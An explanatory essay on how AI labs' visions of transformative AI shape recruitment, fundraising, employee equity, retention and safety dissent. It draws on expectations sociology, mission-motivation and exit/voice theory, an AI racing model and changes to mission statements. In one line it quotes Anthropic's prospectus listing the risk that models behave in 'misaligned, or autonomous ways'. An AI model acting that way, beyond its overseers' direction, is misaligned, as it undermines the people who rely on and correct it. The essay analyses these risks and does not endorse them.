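# How AI labs use visions of transformative AI to recruit, raise money and keep staff

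## The labs, their visions of AI and the effects claimed for them

In current usage, an AI lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the best known. Their leaders say AI will cure diseases and do most of the work people are now paid to do, and that it may endanger humanity. The engineers a lab hopes to hire, the investors it asks for money and the staff it wants to keep all hear the same account.

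A lab's vision is its public account of the future its technology will bring and its own role in that future. Its mission is the narrower purpose it formally commits to in a charter, legal document or public statement. Anthropic's mission is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered a vision when he told prospective investors in a November 2026 video that AI could bring "an age of miracles" (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*, 2026).

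### Transformative AI and AGI

The phrase "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this definition leaves a lot to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed one, which any of several developments would probably meet. AI might be able to do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology that then drives such a transition. It might be able to perform, at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages in 2016. Or an AI-based technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons might drive the transition by itself.

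*Transformative AI*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum about AI and rationality, points out that the definition of transformative AI concerns effects, whereas that of artificial general intelligence (AGI) concerns abilities. A system that was superb at biology and useless at everything else could be transformative without being AGI. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser complained that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it. Businesses might call a new payroll system transformative, so the word can easily sound like advertising.

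AGI roughly means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, but each lab defines it differently. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) compares several of these definitions. OpenAI's, from 2018, is "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google's is AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. A system that met OpenAI's definition could do most paid work, so it would almost by definition be close to transformative, whereas one that met Google's might still be too expensive or unreliable for employers to use. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers the term "transformative AI". His test for it is whether employers would hire AI agents, without knowing they were AI, for half of all jobs weighted by pay. This is close to Karnofsky's wage criterion from a decade earlier.

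These differences can have financial consequences. According to leaked documents that Fletcher and Khan discuss, OpenAI and its investor Microsoft tied AGI to $100 billion of profits in their dealings. Their agreement would have kept Microsoft from benefiting from AGI once OpenAI reached it. Fletcher and Khan conclude that the labs' definitions are political instruments that direct attention to whatever suits each company's business. The agreement supports the narrower point that a definition can change who gets paid. It is weaker evidence about why a lab chose its wording, and OpenAI published its definition a year before Microsoft invested.

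### The labs and their founding aims

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Their stated aim was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve other problems. Many academic researchers at the time thought talk of general intelligence was slightly disreputable. Google bought the company in 2014, for $500 million according to Karnofsky, and in 2023 merged it with another of its research groups to form Google DeepMind.

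OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit. Its founders, among them Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever, wanted to develop AI for the benefit of humanity without having to earn a return, and its funders pledged $1 billion. Its 2018 Charter restated this purpose as ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. Computing soon cost more than donors were giving. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm that could take investment and give staff a financial stake, and in October 2025 it turned that arm into a public benefit corporation under the non-profit's control.

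Dario and Daniela Amodei founded Anthropic in 2021 with several colleagues who had also left OpenAI. Dario had been OpenAI's vice-president of research and Daniela its vice-president of safety and policy, according to a company profile by Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm. Anthropic's public account of itself has included concern about the dangers of AI from the beginning.

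Later labs set their aims at least as high. Musk started xAI in 2023 to understand the universe. His rocket company SpaceX now owns it, as Tom's Hardware noted in *Anthropic files for IPO*. Sutskever left OpenAI and in June 2024 co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which planned a single product, safe superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. In 2025 Meta named its own lab Meta Superintelligence Labs.

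Three of these labs, Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence, have founders who came from OpenAI. Each had to explain why the world should have another AI company, and a vision in which the future depends on who builds the technology provides a reason. Anyone who leaves can make the same argument, which may be part of the reason there are now so many labs.

The labs have also become very large. Anthropic (2026) announced that it had sold 1.127 billion shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each, which implied a company value of about $1.5 trillion. Bhuiyan (2026) reported a lower value of $1.3 trillion at the end of the first day of trading, even though the share price had risen to $97. The most likely explanation is that the higher figure includes several billion shares that the company has promised to staff and others but has not yet issued.

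OpenAI is still private, and its value is less certain. Its chief executive, Altman, ruled out a public listing in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI's Next Round*. Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026) treated $1.25 trillion as the valuation in a completed round. A month later, EconoTimes's *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) still described that figure as a target, and said it had been reduced. The same article put third-quarter revenue at $17 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI. SpaceX went public in June at $1.77 trillion, which covers rockets and satellites as well as xAI. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab are divisions of listed companies and have no market price of their own.

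The labs employ few people relative to these sums. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, according to *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth…* (Fore, 2026). It had fewer than 1,000 at the end of 2024, according to *Anthropic IPO creates over 5,000 of its employee millionaires* (IANS, 2026). Around 2023, Pasricha reported in *Pro Weekly* that Anthropic had 300 employees and OpenAI had 770. At least four in five of Anthropic's current staff therefore joined in about the last two years, when the company was already worth tens of billions of dollars. They may have joined for different reasons than people who came in 2021.

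### How the labs pay their staff

Lab employees receive a salary and usually equity, meaning shares or rights to shares. Some companies grant options to buy shares later at a fixed price, and others promise the shares themselves. For years OpenAI granted units that gave staff a claim on its profits, because its unusual structure made ordinary shares awkward. In each case, employees gain if the company's value rises.

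Staff come to own their grant in stages, a process called vesting. A common schedule lasts four years, with a quarter of the grant vesting after the first year and the rest in small instalments after that. Suppose a lab grants an engineer shares worth $2 million on this schedule, and the lab's value triples within the year. On the first anniversary the engineer owns shares worth $1.5 million and would forfeit another $4.5 million by leaving. The engineer now has a much stronger reason to stay, even if their opinion of AI hasn't changed. Lab values can rise quickly. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, Inquisitr reported, and its public offering six months later valued it at over 50% more.

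Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so labs arrange tender offers, which let staff sell some of their shares at a set price. In August 2026 OpenAI bought back almost $7 billion of shares from current and former employees without bringing in outside investors, according to Sahara (2026), in *OpenAI выкупила у сотрудников акции почти на $7 млрд*. The price valued the company at $852 billion. If the November valuation of $1.25 trillion is right, everyone who sold in August missed a rise of nearly 47% in the company's value. A tender offer lets people turn part of their equity into cash, which gives them some freedom to leave, but in a rising market they also learn that selling early means missing later gains.

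Employees can sell their shares much more easily once their company is listed on the stock market. Most companies bar insiders from selling for some months after listing, but Anthropic let employees other than its founders sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day, and another 35% will become eligible after the company reports its 2026 earnings, Fore writes. Fore puts the staff's combined holdings at about $232 billion, or $44 million per employee. Early hires raise that average considerably. Estimates of how many employees hold more than $100 million range from 400 to 600, while IANS cites reports that about 2,800 hold more than $10 million, which would put the median employee only slightly above $10 million.

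Google and Meta pay AI researchers partly in the parent company's shares, which staff can sell as soon as they vest. The price of those shares depends heavily on advertising, so a Google DeepMind researcher's pay depends less on the success of the lab's vision than it would at Anthropic or OpenAI.

### Public benefit corporations and prospectuses

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm are both public benefit corporations, a form of for-profit company in Delaware law. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), such a company must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and a specific public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. This duty is hard to enforce because only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue over a failure to strike the balance. A member of the public whom the company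 harms has no claim under this rule. In practice, the form mostly gives directors room to put the mission ahead of profit when they want to. Public benefit corporations also don't have to file the yearly public returns that American non-profits do. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, could compare versions of Anthropic's stated purpose only because a researcher had obtained the certificates from the state of Delaware.

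At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the board. The co-founders hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other questions. Separately from their equity, other employees receive a special class of share that has no economic value but carries a vote on a few matters.

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public for the first time must file a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Its main part, the prospectus, describes the company's business, finances, governance and risks. Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, counted 18 risks in the prospectus summary alone, including that the company's models might behave in "misaligned, or autonomous ways". The Commission declared the registration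 effective on 18 November, and Anthropic set its share price the same day (Anthropic, 2026).

The Commission does not vouch for what a prospectus contains. A prospectus carries weight because investors can sue the company, its directors and the banks that sell the shares if an important statement is false or missing. A chief executive's essay or a recruiter's talk seldom carries that legal risk, and a phrase like "age of miracles" is probably too vague for a court to call false. Readers can still disagree about what a prospectus conveys. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, saw a company that wants every investor to know its product poses existential risks, while the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought it played down the danger.

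### Five effects

Admirers and critics of the labs credit their visions with five effects, and do not always keep them apart.

One claimed effect is that a vision attracts recruits who would otherwise have gone to a university, a bank or another technology company. This is plausible but hard to show, because the labs with the grandest visions also offer some of the highest pay and the most computing power. A clean comparison would need a lab with the same pay and computing power but no vision, and almost none exists.

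A vision may also lead people to accept lower pay or to stay at a lab longer. The first effect would appear as pay below what staff could get elsewhere, and the second as a high retention rate, the share of hires still at the lab after a set time. Equity makes both measures hard to interpret. Someone who believes that a lab will build the most important technology in history has reason to think its shares are undervalued, and may accept a lower salary or stay for the full four-year vesting period out of conviction, financial calculation, or a mixture of the two that they could not separate themselves.

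A lab's vision of AI is claimed to make investors put in more money, or put it in sooner. OpenAI in 2015 is the clearest case because it had no product and, as a non-profit, could promise no return. Its founders had little to offer beyond their reputations and their account of what AI might become. They won pledges of $1 billion, although OpenAI later said it had received about $130 million in donations. The vision's effect is much less clear for Anthropic in 2026, because buyers of its shares could also consider its billions of dollars in quarterly revenue.

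A lab's vision of AI could lead it to take more risks or fewer. If its leaders believe that somebody will build AGI soon whatever they do, and that their own company would handle it better than its rivals, slowing down itself looks dangerous to them, and they may accept hazards that would stop an ordinary business. But a company that publicly warns of catastrophe also gives regulators and its own employees grounds to demand caution.

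The same is true of the last effect, on safety dissent, which means objections by staff, raised inside or outside the company, that it is handling the risks of its AI badly. People who joined to make AI safe may be quick to object when they think the lab is failing at it, or they may keep quiet because they think the lab's success is good for the world and do not want to damage it. Silence alone is poor evidence, because it could reflect fear of losing unvested equity, or a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids someone to criticise an employer or former employer. It could also be a selection effect, meaning that the lab hired and kept people who already agreed with it and changed nobody's mind.

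A vision could have any of these effects whether or not the people who state it believe it, though there is fair evidence that some do. In 2016, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more, drawing on long discussions with three researchers, including Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic. They took the idea seriously five years before they had a company whose shares it might help to sell. That is relevant to their honesty, but hardly at all to how the idea affects an investor or a job applicant in 2026. The vision's accuracy is also a separate matter, because even if AI does remake the economy, the vision will have influenced where people work and invest before anyone could know it was right. Sincerity may even strengthen the vision's effect on risk, since a chief executive who expects AGI within a few years has more reason to hurry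 than one who only claims to.

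## Theories of how a vision moves money, people and dissent

Sociologists and economists studied how promises and missions influence people long before AI labs existed. Much of their work concerns other settings, such as hospitals, schools and chemical companies, so applying it to labs takes some care. But it gives reasons to expect the five effects, and it leads to predictions that evidence about the labs could contradict.

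### Promises that help themselves come true

The sociology of expectations studies how claims about a future technology change what people do in the present. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, recommend looking at the future instead of into it. A sociologist who follows this advice examines who makes a forecast and who acts on it, not whether it is correct.

*Promising technology* (Van Lente, 1993) argued that promises turn into requirements. Suppose an engineer tells managers that a new material could purify water cheaply. The managers fund the work because of this promise and set targets to match. The engineer then has to deliver what was only a possibility, and competitors who heard the promise may feel they have to work on it too. Van Lente studied such processes at three scales. At the chemical company AKZO, expectations shaped a research project's agenda and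 protected the project. In membrane technology, a whole community formed around a possible future technology. At the largest scale, Van Lente used the worldwide race to develop high-definition television to illustrate the appeal of technological promise in Western culture generally.

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) summarizes *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) as arguing that promising a technology attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the promise more likely to come true. Barkett applies this argument to OpenAI and Anthropic, along with the related idea of sociotechnical imaginaries, which are shared public visions of a desirable future. OpenAI's early years fit the pattern well, because donors' money helped its founders hire researchers whose results later attracted much larger investors.

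However, money cannot make a technology work if the underlying science fails. Brown and Michael's main case is xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissue in human patients. It promised a convenient supply of donor organs, but there were serious risks that patients' bodies would reject the tissue and that animal diseases would spread to people. Brown and Michael write that failed expectations across clinical biotechnology have sometimes badly damaged the reputation of whole professions and industries. The Expectations Network, a group of scholars formed in 2002, observes that early hype often vastly exceeds what a technology eventually achieves.

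If the theory is right, money and recruits should arrive before a lab has a working product, and a vision should matter less once people can judge the results. Alternatively, researchers may make their boldest promises just after a technical advance, and investors may be responding to the advance rather than the promises. Testing between these explanations would require labs with similar results but different visions, or a lab that changed its vision while its results stayed the same.

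Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that inflated promises brought unprecedented investment to AGI, which he describes as neither clearly defined nor technically feasible. That argument is harder to make about Anthropic in 2026, because its investors could also judge it by its revenue.

Van Lente's idea that promises become requirements also implies that a lab that raises money by promising AGI takes on targets and spending that make it harder to slow down later. This prediction would look wrong if labs often postponed their announced goals and still kept their investors and staff.

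Frightening visions may work in much the same way as hopeful ones. Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, asks why pessimistic stories about AI have spread so well. Bareis (2026), in *Ask Me Anything*, found that the hype about ChatGPT included talk of both an apocalypse and a quasi-religious calling. A technology that could end civilisation must be very powerful, and investors may take more notice of that power than of the warning.

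### Workers who care about a mission

Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, modelled what happens to pay when workers care about their employer's mission. An employer hires one worker for a project that either succeeds or fails. The worker chooses an effort level between 0 and 1, which is also the probability of success. The burden of effort on the worker, in money terms, is half the effort level squared. The employer can't observe effort, so it pays a low fixed wage and adds a bonus, b, if the project succeeds. Success is worth π to the employer. A worker who believes in the mission also values success itself as much as an amount of money, θ.

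A worker does best by setting effort equal to b + θ, the bonus plus the value the worker places on success, so belief in the mission is a perfect substitute for the bonus. If the worker has no good alternative job, the employer does best with a bonus of (π − θ)/2, where π is the value the employer places on success, or with no bonus if θ is greater than π. If π = 0.6, a worker who doesn't care about the mission gets a bonus of 0.3 and succeeds 30% of the time, while a worker with θ = 0.2 gets a bonus of 0.2 and succeeds 40% of the time. The employer's expected gain, before paying the fixed wage, is 0.09 with the first worker and 0.16 with the second.

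Competition for workers changes this result. When people have good offers elsewhere, the employer has to match them, and the bonus becomes the amount the outside market requires minus θ. If the market requires 0.6, the indifferent worker gets a bonus of 0.6 and the committed one gets 0.4. Both make the same effort, so the employer now benefits from the mission only by paying less.

AI researchers have excellent offers elsewhere, so the competitive case is closer to the labs' situation. High pay at a lab is therefore compatible with the theory. The theory predicts that a lab whose mission people believe in will pay somewhat less than a rival would offer the same person, even if both offers are enormous. The $44 million in shares that Anthropic's employees hold on average does little to test this, because it reflects what the shares are worth now, not what employees expected when they took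 the job.

Besley and Ghatak cite evidence from American hospitals. Studies found that for-profit hospitals relied more on performance bonuses for their managers than non-profits did. As managed care, a form of health insurance, increased competition between hospitals, the non-profits tied managers' pay more closely to economic performance. Both findings fit the model, though hospital managers do very different work from AI researchers.

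The model also implies that people will sort themselves among employers according to mission. A larger bonus would make any given worker try harder, but well-matched organisations get more effort with smaller bonuses. Because of this selection effect, a comparison between organisations could wrongly suggest that bonuses make people work less. Besley and Ghatak mostly treat motivation as something workers bring to the job, so the commitment of a lab's staff could also reflect who chose to work there.

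Committed workers can restrain an employer even if they never complain. In the model, the employer gains from a change only if it raises the sum of π and θ. If a lab's new product would raise π from 0.6 to 0.7, but staff disliked it enough to lower θ from 0.2 to 0.05, the sum would fall from 0.8 to 0.75 and the lab would be worse off. A company whose staff cared only about money would launch the product. Besley and Ghatak use this to explain why public bureaucracies resist innovation. A lab could likewise resist a profitable but reckless release, or a sensible precaution that staff think will delay the mission.

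Recruits also have to believe that the employer won't abandon the mission after they join. Besley and Ghatak suggest that a board of trustees can help reassure them. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's controlling non-profit could serve this purpose. If they do, weakening either should make committed people harder or more expensive to hire. The theory assumes that employers can see exactly how motivated each worker is, which is doubtful because applicants to a lab have good reason to exaggerate their motivation.

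### A condition for joining a lab

A simple inequality can illustrate how a vision enters a decision to take a job. It is a simplification for this purpose, with invented numbers, and nobody has estimated it from data. A worker accepts a lab's offer when

w + v·p ≥ u

Here w is the lab's pay, u is the best pay available elsewhere, v is the money value the worker places on the mission succeeding, and p is the amount by which the worker believes joining raises the probability of that success. If u is $3 million, w is $2 million and v is $4 million, then p must be at least 0.25 for the worker to join.

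A 25% effect is implausibly large for one employee among thousands. Someone who thought they would raise the chance of success by one in 5,000 would need to value success at $5 billion to give up $1 million of pay. A few people may value it that highly because they believe humanity's survival is at stake. Most people who give up pay probably have another reason. Besley and Ghatak allow for a "warm glow", the satisfaction of being personally involved in something good, which doesn't depend on making much difference to the outcome.

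These two motives lead to different predictions. Staff who accept lower pay because they expect to affect the outcome should become less willing to do so as a lab grows and each person has less influence. Growth should have much less effect on staff who accept it for the satisfaction of taking part. Anthropic's rapid growth since 2024 would be a good test if researchers had data on the job offers its recruits turned down.

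A vision can attract recruits by making the future sound better, or by persuading them that the lab and their own work are decisive. Telling people that AGI will arrive whoever builds it may make the future more appealing, but it gives them no reason to think that joining matters. A lab that considers AGI inevitable therefore also needs to explain why its own role matters.

The vision can affect w too. Suppose the $2 million offer is half salary and half shares, and the worker expects the shares to triple in value. The offer is then worth $4 million to them, more than the $3 million available elsewhere. They would join even if they placed no value on the mission, but an outsider would think they had taken a $1 million pay cut for it.

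### Leaving, objecting and staying silent

People who join a lab may later think it is behaving badly. Hirschman (1970), in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, distinguished two responses to the decline of a company, organisation or state: exit, which means leaving, and voice, which means saying what is wrong and trying to get it changed. A later article by Hirschman with the same main title describes exit as generally involving no sacrifice unless a person feels loyalty, while voice typically takes time, effort and sometimes money.

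Voice also conveys more information than exit. The financial writer Lowenstein (2025) gives the example of a restaurant customer who tells the waitress that the hamburger is overcooked. The restaurant then knows what is wrong, though it may ignore the complaint. If the customer stops coming instead, the restaurant can only guess why. Similarly, a lab may not know whether a researcher left over safety, pay or a quarrel with a manager unless the researcher explains.

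Lowenstein adds that people who exit can't use voice later, whereas people who complain can still leave. That is only partly true of lab employees. Resigning ends their influence in internal meetings, but it may free them to speak publicly and draw more attention to what they say. Whether they can speak publicly depends partly on their contracts.

Loyalty "holds exit at bay", as Hirschman put it in a phrase that Lowenstein quotes. Employees who won't leave have more reason to use voice, by trying to improve the company from inside. A lab with a strong vision might therefore have few resignations and a lot of internal argument. But managers who know that loyal staff will never leave may feel free to ignore them.

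Employees who stay because of unvested equity can look loyal from outside, but someone who stays only for the money may have no wish to improve anything. Unvested equity can also discourage voice if objecting puts a person's job at risk. Hirschman's assumption that people lose little by leaving therefore fits a shopper much better than a lab employee halfway through a four-year grant.

A second inequality, again invented for illustration, shows how these costs might affect safety dissent. A worker objects to a decision when

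s·g > E + r

where s is the chance that objecting will change the decision and g is the value the worker places on that change. On the other side, E is the equity at risk and r is the value of the influence the worker would lose. E should reflect how likely the loss is. For example, a worker with $8 million of unvested shares who sees a 10% chance of losing them by objecting has an E of $0.8 million.

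Suppose s is 0.05, g is $20 million, E is $0.8 million and r is $0.5 million. The expected benefit of objecting is $1 million and the cost is $1.3 million, so the worker stays silent. If E were zero, the cost would fall to $0.5 million and the same worker, with the same opinion of the decision, would speak. This gives a fairly clear prediction that, other things being equal, objections should become more common once staff have secured their equity, for instance after their shares vest or a tender offer lets them sell. People who still own a lot of shares may hold back anyway, for fear of lowering the price.

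The effect of a grander vision is harder to predict because it raises both g and r. If AI will transform civilisation, preventing a bad decision about it is worth more, and so is keeping a position of influence at a company that will shape the transformation. Suppose the vision doubles g to $40 million, which raises the expected benefit of objecting to $2 million. If r doubles to $1 million, the total cost of objecting is $1.8 million and the worker speaks. If r triples to $1.5 million, the total cost is $2.3 million and the worker stays silent. With E and s unchanged, a grander vision makes speaking more attractive only if s times the increase in g is larger than the increase in r.

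The vision could also raise E by pushing up the share price, which favours silence. Or it could raise s, since a lab that has publicly promised to put safety first may find safety objections hard to dismiss. The theory is therefore consistent with either more or less dissent at more visionary labs, and finding one or the other would show only which forces were stronger in that case.

Hirschman's later article discusses situations in which voice turns from a burden into a benefit for the person objecting. A researcher who joined a lab to make AI safe might well feel this way about a safety dispute, and would find it painful to stay silent. The inequality would then need an extra term for the satisfaction of having spoken, and the researcher might object even with almost no chance of success.

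### Racing to build AI first

The risks a lab takes also depend on its rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI. That team's safety level is the probability that its project succeeds, and if the project fails, everyone suffers a disaster.

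Three other quantities determine how much risk the teams take. The first is the number of teams, n. The second is enmity, e, which measures how much a team minds losing to a rival that builds AI safely. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The third, μ, is the top of the range from which each team's capability is randomly drawn. A team can overtake others by cutting precautions when μ is low, but it gains little from doing so when μ is high, because differences in capability then mostly decide the race.

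The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In the first case, teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety level slightly, by ε, raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth e times the safety level, so the expected gain is about eε/μ times the safety level. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut makes disaster more likely, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when the safety level is μ/(en). If this is 1 or more, the teams take full precautions.

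Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. For μ = 2, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
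| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity never makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. The race is always safest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. Knowing everyone's capability is usually more dangerous than knowing only one's own, though this can reverse when μ and enmity are both low.

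A lab's vision could affect several of these quantities. If it inspires people to found and fund new labs, n rises. If the lab publicises its progress to impress investors and recruits, rivals learn more about its capability. The vision may also reinforce the model's assumption that being first matters enormously. Teams that expected several companies to share the benefits would have less reason to rush. The remaining quantity, μ, depends mostly on the technology, and Armstrong and colleagues see little scope for changing it.

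A vision probably matters most through its effect on enmity, which it could raise or lower. In the model, enmity (e) is the gap in value between winning and losing safely, divided by the gap between winning and disaster. Suppose a lab's leaders value their own success at 100, a rival's at 80 and a disaster at 0. Then e is 0.2. If they come to believe that the rival would misuse AI, and so value its success at only 20, e rises to 0.8. If they instead decide that a disaster would mean human extinction, which they value at −900, e falls to 0.02. Warning about catastrophe should therefore make a lab more careful, while distrusting its rivals should make it less careful. A lab that does both could become more or less careful overall.

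The model leaves out much of how labs work. It has a single race with one winner, and every team has the same enmity towards every other. Armstrong and colleagues suggest varying the enmity and letting the race unfold over time. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion, objected that developers may need some safety to make AI effective in the real world. The objection is fair for everyday reliability, since customers won't pay for a system that constantly fails, but weaker for rare disasters, which may not show up until after a product has sold well.

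Today's labs publish test results and sell competing products, so the case in which every team knows every other team's capability probably fits them best. In that case the strongest team wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3, the winner chooses a safety level of 0.6 if e is 0.5 and 0.3 if e is 1. If the model is roughly right, a leading lab can be expected to relax its precautions when a rival catches up, and to relax them most when its leaders think that rival's victory would be a disaster.

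## What mission statements and leaders' essays say

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race, of the kind Armstrong and colleagues modelled, with too little time for safety precautions.

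In the model's terms, OpenAI was promising to feel no enmity towards a careful rival, and a team without enmity has no reason to cut its precautions. But OpenAI kept the right to judge which rivals were careful enough and how close they were to AGI, so a lab that distrusted all its competitors could keep this promise without ever acting on it.

In April 2026 OpenAI published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which lists five: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Euronews (2026) compared them with the Charter and found nothing about stepping aside for another project. In the closest passage, Altman expects that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further, but he doesn't specify when or promise to stop competing. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so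 the company may regard its promise to step aside as still in force. But in a policy agenda published that month, OpenAI (2026) named the five principles as the guide to its work.

OpenAI also writes about competition differently now. In the Charter, it described competition only as a threat to safety. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that, commercially, "competition drives progress", gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. They still warned about the technology, and called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

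Investors and strong rivals may have changed what OpenAI was willing to promise. Or the promise may have been easy to make in 2018, when the company had little to give up. Either way, an employee who wanted OpenAI to make way for a more careful lab could quote the Charter, but would find almost nothing to quote in the new principles. The change probably makes such an objection less likely to succeed.

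Altman also used the vision to defend the large financial risk in OpenAI's spending. He acknowledged that buying huge amounts of computing power on relatively small revenue looks "weird", and attributed it to the company's belief in universal prosperity. OpenAI may have had other reasons that he didn't mention.

### Missions in official filings

American non-profits have to describe their mission every year to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. These descriptions have some legal weight, because the IRS can use them to decide whether an organisation still deserves its tax exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) collects OpenAI's descriptions for 2016 to 2024.

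| Tax year | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Original version: advance "digital intelligence" to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; help the world build safe AI; share plans and capabilities openly |
| 2018 | Removed the passage about openness and belonging to a larger community |
| 2020 | Shortened "humanity as a whole" to "humanity" |
| 2021 | Replaced "digital intelligence" with "general-purpose artificial intelligence"; undertook to develop and deploy safe AI itself, where it had previously wanted to help the world build it |
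| 2022 | Added the word "safely" before "benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | Replaced the whole text with one sentence: to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity |

OpenAI's removal of "safely" from its mission statement in 2024 drew the most criticism. Fortune (2026) connected the change to OpenAI's restructuring and reported concern that the company would put profit ahead of safety. Willison's comparison shows that OpenAI added the word only in 2022, whereas Fortune wrote that every earlier filing included it. The versions before 2022 did all mention safe AI in some form. The Fletcher School, which also analysed the change, points out that non-profits use these public filings to signal their missions.

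The missing word is weaker evidence than it appears. OpenAI's new sentence is nearly identical to the mission in its 2018 Charter, which it wrote before it had a for-profit arm. Another part of the same filing, OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, still refers to building AI "that safely benefits humanity". The non-profit reported one employee for 2024, and few engineers are likely to read its tax return before joining the company it controls.

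OpenAI's removal of the phrase about financial return may matter more. The company had kept it in its filings through the 2023 tax year, four years after creating an arm that could take investors' money. Altman signed the tax return without it in November 2025, a few weeks after the restructuring. The new mission statement was less idealistic and described the organisation more accurately.

Anthropic's stated purpose has changed less. In its 2021 certificate of incorporation, according to Willison, the company undertook to develop advanced AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Every later certificate up to 2024 replaces that list with "the long term benefit of humanity". Neither version contains the word "safe"; the closest word is "responsibly". The later wording is also vaguer, because hardly anyone could show that a company had failed humanity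 in the long term, while people could at least argue about whether a product had improved culture or society this year.

The labs with larger parent companies have equally broad aims. Google DeepMind has described its mission as building AI responsibly to benefit humanity. Musk's stated purpose for xAI, to understand the universe, has no obvious connection to any product. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in July 2025 about bringing "personal superintelligence" to everyone. All these missions could attract a recruit, but none includes a condition under which the lab would slow down. OpenAI's promise in the Charter was unusual in including one.

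### Two essays from 2024

The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic gave much fuller accounts of the future in two essays published within weeks of each other. Altman's *The Intelligence Age* appeared in September 2024 and is about 1,000 words long. Altman's nearer promises include personal assistants, customised education and help with healthcare, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman predicts "Intelligence Age"*. Futurism picked out his grander promises of fixing the climate, establishing a space colony and discovering all of physics. Altman thought superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days" (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*).

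Amodei's essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, came out in October and is about ten times as long. It described a future in which everything goes right. Amodei wrote that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, eliminating most cancers and doubling the human lifespan. He explained that he had mostly avoided such talk because AI companies that praise AI can sound like propagandists. He wrote the essay anyway because he thought people needed hope as well as fear to motivate them. He was addressing humanity in general, which includes the people a lab might recruit.

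Barkett analysed both essays as attempts to create a sociotechnical imaginary. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim developed this concept to describe a vision of a desirable future that people hold collectively, institutions support and leaders act out in public. The vision includes both a forecast and a view of how people ought to live. Once it is established, people no longer see its assumptions as choices. Jasanoff and Kim mainly studied governments, including South Korea's, which promoted nuclear power. In their sense, a national nuclear programme becomes an imaginary when citizens see it as simply the direction their country is going.

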